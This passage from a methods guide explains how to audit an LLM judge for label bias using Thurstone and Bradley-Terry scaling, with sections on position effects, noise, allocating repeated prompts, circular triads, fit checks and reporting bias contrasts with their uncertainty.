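A strong position effect can make a social bias look smaller than it is. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman, and the candidate in its favoured place in 92.8%. These figures imply that in the unfavoured place, women won about 12% of the time and men only about 2%. The average of 54.8% corresponds to a distance of 0.12 between women and men, but adding a position term raises the estimate to 0.40. This calculation assumes that the position effect was equally strong at every level of quality and in every profession,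 which is only roughly true.

Because the position effect varies with quality, a single b for the whole audit will leave some shrinkage. An auditor with enough data can fit a separate b for each group of similar texts. This variation also makes it more important to run the same texts in both orders, because a position effect that differs between texts will not cancel out if some texts appear in only one order.

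### Orders for a triplet

Three texts can appear in six orders, so an audit that rotates three labels over three texts needs 3 × 6 = 18 prompts per set. Comparing the same texts in pairs also takes 18 prompts, because each of the three labellings has three pairs and each pair has two orders. The triplet prompts are longer, but a full ranking gives more information than a single paired comparison.

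An auditor who doesn't vary the order of the texts could mistake an effect of position for an effect of the labels. Suppose the auditor always lists the texts as H, N, A, and the judge assigns all three the same value, except that the middle position adds 0.5. With the noise of each item set to 1, the judge will pick N 48% of the time and H and A 26% each. The auditor would wrongly conclude that any author label makes a text less appealing.

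Three of the six orders (HNA, NAH and AHN) are enough to put each text in each place once. But H comes before N in two of them and after it in only one, so an effect of relative order could still favour H. Using all six orders removes this problem. The model then needs two position terms, one for the first place and one for the middle, both measured relative to the last.

Testing twice as many pairs in one order each can be a better use of prompts than testing each pair in both orders. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs, correcting for position in the statistical model when each pair ran in one order. The single-order design often did better when there were few comparisons, and the two performed similarly when there were many. The correction was essential for Llama2-7B, which gave the first text an average probability of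 0.78, but made little difference for Mistral-7B, at 0.51. With a single order, however, an auditor cannot see whether the judge's choice changes when the same two texts are swapped.

### When counterbalancing hides the bias

Suppose a judge always answers "A", whatever the texts. If the auditor shows every pair in both orders, H wins exactly half the comparisons, so the judge looks perfectly neutral. The position term b doesn't help, because H wins 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other. This makes b infinite, so any finite preference for H fits the data equally well.

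Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this pattern in a test of values. They gave nine models 18 two-option dilemmas and collected 40 answers per dilemma, half of them with the option letters swapped. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times under both arrangements, so each option received half its choices. The model mostly gave the same letter under both arrangements on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on all 18. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 9, but a model with no preference would do so on about a third by chance, so the researchers treat its result as undetermined.

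The pattern depended on whether reasoning was enabled. With reasoning, Opus gave the same letter on 22% of dilemmas instead of 61%, and DeepSeek on 22% instead of 100%. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.06 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means an even split on every dilemma and 1 means complete agreement with one side. DeepSeek had appeared neutral because of its settings, though the researchers do not claim that its answers with reasoning reflect its true values.

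Their remedy is to record, for each item, whether the most common letter stays the same when the options swap places, and to report the share of items where it does next to the main result. If that share is clearly above chance, the auditor should not interpret a result near 50% as neutrality. The auditor can also report results for the remaining items, though these may not be typical of the whole set.

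In the running audit, a judge that always picks the first text does not favour human authors in practice, because nothing about the texts affects its choices. That also makes it useless to the company. If the company fixes this by letting the judge reason, a label bias may appear, so the auditor would have to repeat the audit with the new settings.

### Where the noise comes from

In Thurstone's model, distances are multiples of the noise, so an auditor needs to know what causes the noise. In an LLM audit, the judge's choices can vary because of random token sampling, the wording of the prompt or differences between texts.

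If the auditor repeats the same prompt, only the random choice of tokens varies, and the temperature controls how much. Suppose the judge answers with a single letter and gives H's letter a probability of 0.7 at a temperature of 1. The log-odds are 0.85. Halving the temperature doubles them to 1.69, so H wins 84% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, H wins 99.98% of the time. The same preference is then ten times as large on the Bradley-Terry scale, because temperature changes the scale's unit. Scores from repeats at different temperatures therefore can't be compared without a correction.

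At temperatures near zero, there is almost no noise to measure. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, had GPT-4.1 mini compare every pair among 100 short poems in both orders, at a temperature of 0.1, and ran the experiment three times. The share of pairs in which the model picked the same position in both orders was 39.01%, 38.95% and 39.03%, so the second and third runs added very little.

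A low temperature can also conceal a real preference. Yin and colleagues give an example in which option a is worth 5, option b is worth 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2 to an option's value. Without noise, whichever option comes first wins, so each wins half the time across the two orders. If random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's value, b wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% on average. They call such a preference fragile. When they repeated the colour comparisons at a temperature of 1, they found a statistically significant preference in 8 of 12 cases, even though they had chosen those pairs because order decided the winner at a temperature of zero.

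An auditor should therefore run the main audit at the temperature the company uses, and add a smaller test at a higher temperature if the order of the options decides most choices. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the auditor can also read the preference from one prompt. Liusie and colleagues did this by dividing the probability of the letter A by the combined probability of A and B. With 48 of the 240 possible comparisons for each set of 16 summaries, using probabilities instead of verdicts raised the rank correlation between Llama2-13B's scores and human ratings from 0.33 to 0.38. The correlation was 0.39 with all 240 comparisons.

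Varying the prompt's wording adds a different kind of noise. Li tried omitting the type of text, translating the prompt into Chinese and removing the opening instructions. Each change moved a model's estimated error rate by more than a third on average, up for most models but down for Gemini. A score averaged over several wordings is therefore a better guide to how the judge will behave when someone edits the prompt. The question must stay the same across wordings, though, and a translation might change it. When Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between two shades of blue, it consistently chose one in English and the other in Hebrew.

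Different texts add noise because they differ in quality and because a label may help some texts more than others. This variation exists even at temperature zero. A judge that always gives the same answer for a pair will still choose H for some pairs and A for others, and the proportion will shift smoothly as the label effect grows.

The sources of noise are independent, so their variances add. Suppose a label adds 0.5 to a text's value, and the difference in value between two texts has a standard deviation of 0.5 from the random choice of tokens and 1.2 from differences between texts. Repeating one prompt with equally good texts gives a distance of 0.5/0.5 = 1, so H wins 84% of the time. Using fresh texts each time gives a total noise of √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3 and a distance of 0.5/1.3 = 0.38, so H wins 65% of the time. The label has the same effect on the judge in both designs, but the second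 result describes what would happen with new texts, which is usually what the company wants to know.

### What repeats are worth

Repeats of a prompt resemble each other more than answers about different texts do, so they provide less information than their number suggests. The within-set correlation measures this resemblance. It is 0 if repeats vary as much as answers about different texts, and 1 if a repeat always gives the same answer. With m repeats of each text set and a correlation of ρ, the number of comparisons is equivalent to

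(total comparisons) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose an auditor compares H and A in 50 text sets, repeats each comparison 20 times, and finds a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 answers are worth 1,000/10.5, or about 95 independent comparisons.

| Text sets | Repeats of each | Prompts | Equivalent independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 67 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 83 |
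| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 95 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 667 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 50 text sets, repeats cannot provide more than the equivalent of 100 independent comparisons. An auditor who treated the 1,000 repeated answers as independent would calculate a margin of error of 3 percentage points for a win rate near 50%, when the correct margin is 10. The 18 prompts that rotate labels and orders don't count as repeats here, because each one helps cancel out the effects of text quality or position.

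Other work supports adding new items rather than more repeats. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the total variance of a test result into data variance, from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, from the model's varying answers. Repeats reduce only prediction variance. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) adds that at a fixed budget, more repeats reduce only part of the noise from individual calls, because they leave fewer items to average over.

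Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested several ways of dividing a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for LLMs. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for under 3%. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added questions until they ran out and then added wordings. When many calls were available, this plan had about half the error of asking every question once with a single wording.

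The best division depends on the task. In a test of whether chatbot responses were safe, Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance, and wording alone for less than 0.5%. An auditor testing one company's judge does not need to average over judges, but an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about LLM judges in general should include several.

*GYROval* (2026) describes an older experiment that compared repeats with counterbalancing. With six GPT-4 answers per question, repeating one order gave 60.9% agreement with people, and splitting the answers between orders gave 62.5%. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. *GYROval* also cites an analysis in which increasing the number of repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

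Some repeats are still useful, because without them an auditor cannot tell random variation from differences between texts. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, use disagreements between repeated runs to calculate the margin of error. On a coding benchmark, with 1,100 outputs for each model configuration, their method gave narrower intervals than random sampling in 15 of 16 cases, with a median reduction of 31%. An auditor can also concentrate repeats on the items where they help most. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) considers how to divide a fixed number of queries among items when a judge rates some more erratically than others. The average over a fixed set of items is most precise when each item receives queries in proportion to the standard deviation of its noise.

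### All pairs, random pairs or chosen pairs

The running audit has only three labels, so it can compare every pair. Choosing which pairs to compare is harder in a study with many items, because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 500 items, that is 124,750 pairs, and running each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons.

The researcher can omit some pairs, but the rest must connect all the items. Suppose a study compares human-labelled texts only with each other, and AI-labelled texts only with each other. Adding 5 to the score of every human-labelled text would not change the predictions for any of these comparisons, so the study could not measure the label bias. Two groups of items need at least one comparison between them, and in practice they need many. If 20 comparisons of a single, evenly matched pair are the only link, the distance between the groups has a margin of error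 of about 0.55, even with thousands of comparisons within each group. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) also warns that scores may be unstable when the comparisons are sparse or poorly connected.

The audit does not need to compare texts from different sets, because each set contains all three labels and the model assumes that a label has the same average effect in every set. The auditor can therefore learn how far apart the labels are without knowing whether the texts in one set are better than those in another.

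The simplest way to use fewer prompts is to compare a random sample of the pairs. Liusie and colleagues found that a random sample of as few as 2% of all comparisons could rank hundreds of texts about as well as the full set. In tests with 658 exam questions and 1,056 stories, increasing the number of comparisons per text from 5 to 50 raised the rank correlation with human ratings by an average of only 0.008.

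Adaptive selection uses the results so far to choose the next pair. One common rule picks the pair with the largest value of

p(1 − p) × (variance of the estimated difference between the two scores)

where p is the current estimate of one item's chance of winning. The first part favours close contests, because a comparison with an obvious winner provides little information. The second part favours pairs whose distance is still uncertain. Liusie and colleagues tested a simpler version that uses only the variance and can choose all the pairs in advance. With 48 comparisons among 16 summaries, it raised correlations by 0.005 to 0.008 compared with random pairs, and the advantage disappeared as comparisons accumulated.

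The benefit was more consistent in the simulations with 1,000 texts in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025), where pairing texts with similar scores always produced a better ranking than pairing them at random. Having the simulated judge rank lists of ten texts saved far more calls. Three rounds of lists used the equivalent of 1,500 calls and gave a correlation of 0.93 with the true order, while 24 rounds of pairs used 12,000 calls and gave 0.92. However, position did not affect the simulated choices, whereas a real judge might favour certain places in a list. Full counterbalancing would be impractical because ten texts have over 3.6 million possible orders.

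Adaptive selection can also make scores look more reliable than they are. Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed 101 sets of human comparisons using a standard measure of reliability, the share of the variation in scores that does not come from estimation error. Average reliability was 0.92 in the 19 adaptive sets and 0.85 in 32 non-adaptive sets with similar numbers of comparisons per item. The two groups came from different studies, so this gap alone does not prove that adaptive selection inflated reliability, but Bramley and Vitello had already demonstrated the effect.

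If all the items are equally good and the judge decides by coin toss, an item that wins its first few comparisons by luck will next face other lucky winners. Beating some of them makes it look strong, and it rarely faces the early losers that could show it is no better than they are. The scores spread out, and the reliability measure counts the spread as real differences between items. Checking the scores against a fresh random sample of pairs would expose the problem.

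Kinnear and colleagues conclude that ten comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable scale. This guideline is based on studies of people and applies to the scores of individual items, which often differ widely. A label effect is an average over many items and may be much smaller than those differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a label that wins 54% of the time, an auditor needs about 1,200 independent comparisons, whether they come from 100 texts or 1,000.

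Adaptive selection is therefore poorly suited to the running audit. It works better for finding the best items, as in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, which picks pairs that help identify the top items. An auditor measuring a label effect already knows which comparisons matter and can schedule them equally from the start.

### What recent studies spent

Totals can be misleading unless you know how many different items they cover. The table gives the number of prompts for each model or judge at one temperature.

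| Study | Different material | Orders | Repeats | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, pairs of colours | 4 pairs | 2 | 50 | 400 |
| Yin and colleagues, triplets of colours | 4 triplets | 6 | 40 | 960 |
| Yin and colleagues, pairs of résumés | 16 pairs, each with 24 assignments of names | 2 | 1 | 768 |
| Won and colleagues, dilemmas | 18 dilemmas | 2 | 20 | 720 |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases*, summaries | 1,200 pairs | 2 | 1 | 2,400 |
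| Li, one type of text | 4,950 pairs of 100 texts | 2 | 3 | 29,700 |

The colour experiments used many repeats to find out whether order concealed a preference within a particular pair. They measured those preferences well but provide little evidence about colours in general. The study of summaries used each pair once in each order, so it gives better evidence of how often position changes a judge's verdict on new material.

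### Dividing a fixed budget

An auditor with 1,800 prompts could divide them as follows.

1. Run a pilot with 10 text sets, using all 18 combinations of labels and orders and repeating each prompt once. This takes 360 prompts.
2. Use the pilot to estimate the position effect, the within-set correlation and the share of items for which the judge picks the same place in every order. If that share is high, investigate the judge's settings before spending more.
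3. Spend the remaining 1,440 prompts on 80 new text sets, running each combination once.
4. Divide several wordings of the prompt among the new sets, and keep one wording throughout each set so that wording does not mix with labels or orders. This adds variety without adding prompts.
5. If suitable texts run out, run the existing sets with new wordings before repeating identical prompts.

More repeats make sense only when new texts are expensive. If preparing a text set costs C, running all its prompts once costs c, and ρ is the correlation between label effects measured in two runs of the same set, the most efficient number of runs is

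√((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

When the correlation is 0.5, the auditor should run each set once if preparing it costs no more than running it, and three times if preparing it costs nine times as much as a single run. At a temperature of zero the correlation is close to 1, so a second run is rarely worthwhile, even when the texts are expensive to prepare.

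## Checking that one scale fits the choices

A fitting program returns a score for every item, even if no single scale can explain the judge's choices. For example, if the judge preferred H to N, N to A and A to H, the program would still give each item a score. The auditor therefore needs to check the fit before interpreting the distances between scores.

### What can make a single scale wrong

The judge may use several criteria at once. Suppose it picks whichever text is better on at least two of clarity, accuracy and style, and ranks three texts like this:

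| Text | Clarity | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Q | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| R | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Q beats P on accuracy and style, P beats R on clarity and accuracy, and R beats Q on clarity and style. These results form a circular triad, so no three points on a line can reproduce them. A judge can use several criteria without causing this problem if it always adds them up with the same weights, because the total is a single scale.

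Case V also fails when noise differs between items. This pulls the noisier item's win rates towards 50%, usually without creating circular preferences. The order of the texts or the wording of the question may also determine the answers, in which case the scores reflect the prompt more than the texts.

No single check covers all of these problems.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
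|---|---|---|
| Circular triads | Winners that contradict each other | Wrong distances between items in a consistent order |
| Predicted and observed proportions | Distances that don't add up, or unequal noise | Opposite effects that cancel out in pooled results |
| Held-out choices | Scores that fit only the choices used to calculate them | Wrong distances, if the auditor looks only at accuracy |
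| Refitting on halves | Scores that depend on which texts or prompts the auditor used | Flaws that both halves share |

A judge that consistently favours human labels or long texts can pass all four checks. They test whether a scale describes the choices, and a biased judge's choices may fit a scale very well.

### Counting circular triads

Kendall and Babington Smith published the standard count in 1940. It needs one winner for every pair among n items. If three items are not circular, exactly one of them beats the other two. An item with s wins beats s(s − 1)/2 different pairs of rivals, so adding this up over all items gives the number of triads that are not circular. The rest are circular:

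circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all items

Suppose a judge compares every pair of five texts, which win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. Five texts form 10 triads. The texts beat both of the others in 6, 1, 1, 0 and 0 triads respectively, which accounts for 8 of the 10. The other 2 are circular.

The consistency coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of this count to the largest possible count, which for n items is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. For five texts the maximum is 5, so a count of 2 gives a coefficient of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The coefficient is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible.

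A coefficient of 0.6 is only slightly above the 0.5 that a judge tossing a coin would average, since a quarter of that judge's triads would be circular. Such a judge would produce no circular triads at all 12% of the time, so five items with one verdict per pair are too few to rule out guessing. R Documentation's *circular* describes software that calculates the coefficient and tests the number of circular triads against totally random choices. Passing that test shows that the judge is not guessing, but it doesn't show that one scale fits the choices.

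Circular triads also arise when one scale fits perfectly, because noise sometimes lets the weaker item win. If H beats N 69% of the time, N beats A 69% of the time and H beats A 80% of the time, a single set of three independent comparisons is circular with a probability of

0.69 × 0.69 × 0.20 + 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.80 = 17%

The auditor can simulate choices from the fitted scores and check whether the real judge produces clearly more circular triads than the simulation. With many comparisons per pair, the auditor can instead count circular triads among the majority winners, where most of the noise has averaged out. The running audit has only three labels and therefore one triad, so the fact that this triad isn't circular is only weak evidence of a good fit.

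### How often LLM judges contradict themselves

Published rates of inconsistency vary partly because researchers count different things. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four LLMs compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the LLMs judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triads were circular, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one circular triad, because eight summaries form 56 triads. A single circular triad still leaves Kendall's coefficient of consistence at 0.95. More worryingly, 30% of Mistral-Small's triads were circular on one document, slightly more than the 25% expected from random choices.

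*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of responses belong to at least one cycle, of any length, for Qwen2.5-Max. It treats a verdict that changes with the order as a tie. By a similar measure, four of the five texts in the example above (80%) are in a cycle, although only 20% of the triads are circular.

A low rate can also come from a judge whose choices barely depend on the texts. If the auditor always lists the texts alphabetically and the judge always picks the first, its choices never form a cycle. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when ten models compared summaries. Mistral-7B's choices contained no cycle in 95% of random sets of five, but it picked the same summary after a swap in only 60% of pairs. They also negated the question, which should reverse the answer, but Llama-3-8B reversed its choice only 49% of the time.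 Asking the opposite question is an easy way to find answers that depend on the prompt.

Written reasoning made all ten models less consistent on this task. For DeepSeek, the share of sets without a cycle fell from 93% to 79%. The researchers suggest that reasoning may lead a model to apply different standards to different pairs. An auditor who lets the judge reason in order to reduce its position effect should therefore repeat the count.

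### Whether consistency should rise with the number of items

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) studied circular triads in decisions about who should get help first. Three small open-weight models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared pairs of homeless households and pairs of emergency patients. The datasets had between 325 and 698 cases. Each model judged about 40% of the pairs, so the researchers estimated the consistency coefficient from the triads with all three verdicts.

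They first worked out what the Bradley-Terry model predicts for equally spaced items. If neighbours are one unit of log-odds apart, three neighbours in a row form a circular triad 13% of the time, but three items spaced five units apart do so only about once in 11,000 times. As the list grows, the number of close triads rises in proportion to n and the number of all triads in proportion to n³. In a long list, almost every triad therefore contains an easy comparison, and the coefficient approaches 1.

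The real coefficients stayed roughly flat instead of rising as the number of cases grew. They ended between 0.79 and 0.93, so about 2% to 5% of triads were circular. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models' noise does not depend on the distance between items in the way Bradley-Terry assumes.

That conclusion does not follow from the flat line. In the calculation, each new item moves the extremes of the scale further apart. In the experiment, the smaller groups were random samples of the same cases, so a larger group mostly fills in the gaps between existing cases. A randomly chosen triad is therefore equally likely to be circular in a group of 50 or 500, even if one scale fits perfectly. To test the prediction, researchers would have to add increasingly extreme cases, or compare the number of circular triads with the number the fitted scores predict.

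### Comparing predicted and observed proportions

A residual check uses the margin of each pair as well as the winner, whereas circular triads use only the winner. For each pair, the auditor subtracts the predicted proportion p from the observed one and divides the difference by the standard deviation expected from chance, √(p(1 − p)/m), where m is the number of independent comparisons of that pair. The table shows the results for the maximum-likelihood scores from the audit's earlier example.

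| Pair | Predicted | Observed | Residual, 100 comparisons | Residual, 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H against N | 67.3% | 69% | +0.4 | +3.6 |
| N against A | 67.3% | 69% | +0.4 | +3.6 |
| H against A | 81.5% | 80% | −0.4 | −4.0 |

Fitting two distances to three proportions leaves one independent check, so the squared residuals should add up to about 1 on average if Thurstone's model is right. With 100 comparisons per pair, they add up to 0.4, which is consistent with the model. With 10,000, they add up to 41, so the model is almost certainly wrong, but its predictions are still within two percentage points of the observed proportions. The auditor should report both the test result and the size of the misfit.

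With more items, the pattern of residuals can suggest the cause of the misfit. If all of one item's win rates are closer to 50% than predicted, that item probably has more noise than the others. If the residuals change sign when the texts swap places, the Thurstone model needs a position term.

This check can miss a label that helps some texts and hurts others, because the pooled proportions may still fit one scale perfectly. The auditor should also calculate residuals separately for each kind of text.

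Good residuals do not show that the scale measures the right thing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted a rating model separately to human and LLM judgments of 1,600 summaries. Both sets of standardised residuals had a mean close to 0 and a standard deviation close to 1, as expected when the model fits, but the human and LLM quality scores had a correlation of only 0.37.

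### When the order is right but the gaps do not add up

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) examined AlpacaEval, a test that ranks chatbots by their win rates against one fixed baseline model. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they compared all 20 models with each other and found no cycles in the overall win rates, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But the distances between models did not quite add up. GPT-4-Turbo drew level with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

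Small discrepancies like this can change the ranking of models with similar scores. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. On average, 61% kept their rank between any two baselines. Exact rank is a strict measure, and some of these changes would happen by chance among similar models even if one scale fitted the choices.

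Position effects explained part of the inconsistency on individual questions. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers in both orders instead of one random order, the inconsistency fell by 17% to 44%. Some remained even on questions where swapping the answers never changed the winner. The researchers recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores, which raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.950 to 0.964 after adjusting for answer length.

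The running audit avoids this weakness by comparing H and A with each other as well as with N.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, August 2026) tests gaps more directly by asking for them in dollars. The researchers gave six LLMs a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences. They then asked either for the most that person would pay for one item, or for the price change that would make two offers equally attractive. If someone would pay at most $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both have the same list price, the price change should be $50. The researchers asked each model 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, 15 times each.

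They then looked for the dollar values that best fitted all the average answers. No model was consistent overall. Five of the six failed the test in all nine groups of questions, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The best-fitting values differed from the answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotel rooms. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the model's answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

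Qwen had the largest misfit of the six models for both flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied too much for the test to detect the misfit reliably, so having only four failures does not make it the most consistent model.

Ford and colleagues also point out that a consistent order does not guarantee consistent amounts. A model might value A at $30 more than B, B at $40 more than C, and A at $100 more than C. The order is consistent, but the first two amounts imply that A is worth $70 more than C, not $100.

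The study gives an auditor a reason to check that ratings and paired comparisons agree before putting them on the same scale. It does not show that Thurstone's model fails for LLMs, because it did not test scores calculated from repeated choices.

### Predicting choices the model has not seen

A common method is to fit the scores to 80% of the comparisons and use them to predict the winners of the other 20%. Held-out accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct. It reveals when the scores have fitted chance patterns, but it is almost no test of the distances between scores.

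Suppose the true distances are 0.25 from H to N, 0.25 from N to A and 0.5 from H to A, with the noise of the difference set to 1. A faulty analysis multiplies every distance by four.

| Pair | True win rate | Win rate predicted by the faulty scores |
|---|---|---|
| H against N | 60% | 84% |
| N against A | 60% | 84% |
| H against A | 69% | 98% |

In both sets of scores, the same item in each pair scores higher. If the pairs appear equally often, both sets have an accuracy of 63%, although the estimated bias is four times as large in one as in the other. No scores could be more accurate, since the judge picks the less favoured item in the remaining 37% of comparisons. Low accuracy can therefore mean that a label has a small effect, not necessarily that the scale fits badly.

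Log loss does depend on the distances between scores. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the choice the judge made, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. The correct scores have a log loss of 0.655, and the inflated ones 0.956. The inflated scores therefore do worse than giving every item a 50% chance, which has a log loss of 0.693.

The scale can be checked by comparing how well its scores and each pair's win rate in the fitting data predict new choices. If the win rates predict better, the scale is probably leaving out something real. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, compared the two methods using two LLM judges and 20 chatbots. Bradley-Terry scores predicted slightly better in every setting, with a log loss 0.001 to 0.007 lower on average. But when the researchers combined this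 check with three others, including one of residuals, they found signs of a poor fit in GPT-5's choices in four of eight task categories. In two of those categories, at least two checks showed these signs.

Held-out log loss can also help an auditor choose between models. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of several LLM judges, uses it to decide whether to include a threshold for ties.

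The meaning of the test depends on which comparisons the auditor holds out. Holding out random comparisons makes the test easy, because nearly identical prompts end up in both the fitted and held-out data. If the auditor holds out whole sets of texts, the test shows whether the label effects apply to new texts. Holding out every comparison between H and A tests whether the scale can predict those choices from the other comparisons, much as Thurstone did when he recovered erased proportions.

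### Refitting on halves of the data

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* sets the goal that scores should not depend on which judges and prompts the evaluator used. An auditor can test this by splitting the text sets in half, fitting each half separately and comparing the distance from H to A between the two fits.

Splitting the texts by wording, topic or length can reveal a real difference, while a random split mainly shows how much chance affects the result. If the distance is 0.35 for stories and 0.05 for instructions, each with a standard error of 0.06, the difference of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.085. The difference is then 3.5 standard errors, and a single distance of 0.20 would describe neither kind of text. The auditor should choose the splits in advance, or confirm a surprising one with new texts, because with enough splits some differences will look large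 by chance.

Stable scores can still come from inconsistent choices. If a judge always prefers P to R, R to Q and Q to P, its choices are inconsistent in the same way in both halves, so the scores still match. Pokharel and colleagues compared rankings from two runs using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On the data about homeless families, Qwen's rankings had a tau of 0.93 and a consistency coefficient of 0.79. Llama's rankings were less stable, with a tau of 0.88, but its choices were more consistent, with a coefficient of 0.87.

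They suggest starting with every pair among about 30 items, which takes 435 comparisons. If the choices are consistent but the rankings change between runs, more comparisons should help. If many triads are circular, they argue that more data will not fix the problem. That is true when the preferences themselves are circular, but repeated comparisons can remove circles caused by noise, so the cause is worth checking first.

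### What to do when a check fails

The prompt is the easiest thing to fix. The auditor can present each pair in both orders, add a position term and try another wording. If the problem is one item's noise, Thurstone's Case III may fit better, provided there are enough items to test it. For audits with several judges, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) modify Bradley-Terry in *Who can we trust?* by dividing every distance by a noise level estimated for each judge, so that inconsistent judges have less influence on the shared scores. With only one judge, this changes only the unit of the scale.

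Deleting the contradictory choices is risky. When Huang and colleagues kept only the prompts that produced the fewest short cycles, their rankings moved closer to human ones. With GPT-5 as the judge, the average distance between the two fell from 0.068 to 0.056, on a scale where 0 is the same order and 1 is the reverse. Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest choices needed to remove all cycles, and found no consistent improvement. In a bias audit, cycles are most likely when texts are close in quality, which is also when a label is most likely to decide the winner, so removing cycles could change the effect the auditor wants to measure.

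If the label effect differs between contexts, the auditor should fit and report a separate scale for each. If the judge seems to be mixing criteria, the auditor can ask about clarity, accuracy and style in separate prompts and build a scale for each. The auditor can also fit a statistical model that gives each item a position on two or more hidden scales whose importance varies between comparisons, but this requires many more items than the audit's three labels.

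Before adding dimensions, we can use the Hodge decomposition to check how much of the data they would explain. It splits the observed distances into a part that fits one set of scores and a cyclic part that doesn't. In the audit's example, the cyclic part comes from the 0.150 discrepancy between the sum of the two short distances and the long one. It accounts for only 0.6% of the sum of the squared distances, so a second dimension would add almost nothing.

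If the circular part is large and persists with new texts and prompts, the auditor should not report a single score. The win rates for each pair still validly describe the judge's choices. An auditor who mainly wants to know whether the judge favours human-labelled texts over AI-labelled ones can report how often H beats A in direct comparisons, with both labels rotated over the same texts and shown in both orders.

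## Reporting the size of the bias and its uncertainty

If one scale fits the choices, the auditor can report the bias as a contrast, the score of H minus the score of A. In the running audit, the contrast is 0.89 with the noise of the difference set to 1, so the judge should choose a human-labelled text over an equally good AI-labelled one about 81% of the time. Reporting both numbers helps, because other researchers can use the contrast in calculations but most readers will only understand the percentage.

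For groups of items, the contrast is the mean score of one group minus the mean score of the other. If three nationalities score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and three others score 0.2, 0 and −0.2, the contrast is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) fitted a score for each of 180 professional tasks, then combined them to compare nine economic sectors, such as real estate and health care.

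The uncertainty of a contrast depends on how the errors in the scores are related:

variance of (H − A) = variance of H + variance of A − 2 × covariance of H and A

Suppose the audit has 100 independent comparisons per pair and fixes N at zero. The scores of H and A then each have a standard error of 0.108. Treating their errors as independent would give the contrast a standard error of 0.153, but the correct value is 0.114. Both scores are distances from N, so an error in N's position shifts both equally and cancels out in the contrast. Wang and colleagues carried covariances of this kind through to their sector scores.

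### Why the same bias can have two sizes

Suppose two judges both value a human-labelled text 0.4 more than an AI-labelled one on a shared scale. The noise in this difference has a standard deviation of 1 for the first judge and 0.5 for the second. The contrast is therefore 0.4 for the first judge and 0.8 for the second, so the first picks the human-labelled text 66% of the time and the second picks it 79% of the time. An auditor who sees only these choices cannot tell whether the second judge has a stronger bias or less noise. Changing the temperature or the unit can also change the contrast without changing the bias.

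Rescaling each judge's scores to a standard deviation of 1 removes the difference the auditor wants to measure.

| Judge | Scores of H, N and A | H beats A | Rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90, 0, −0.90 | 96% | 1, 0, −1 |
| Y | 0.09, 0, −0.09 | 57% | 1, 0, −1 |

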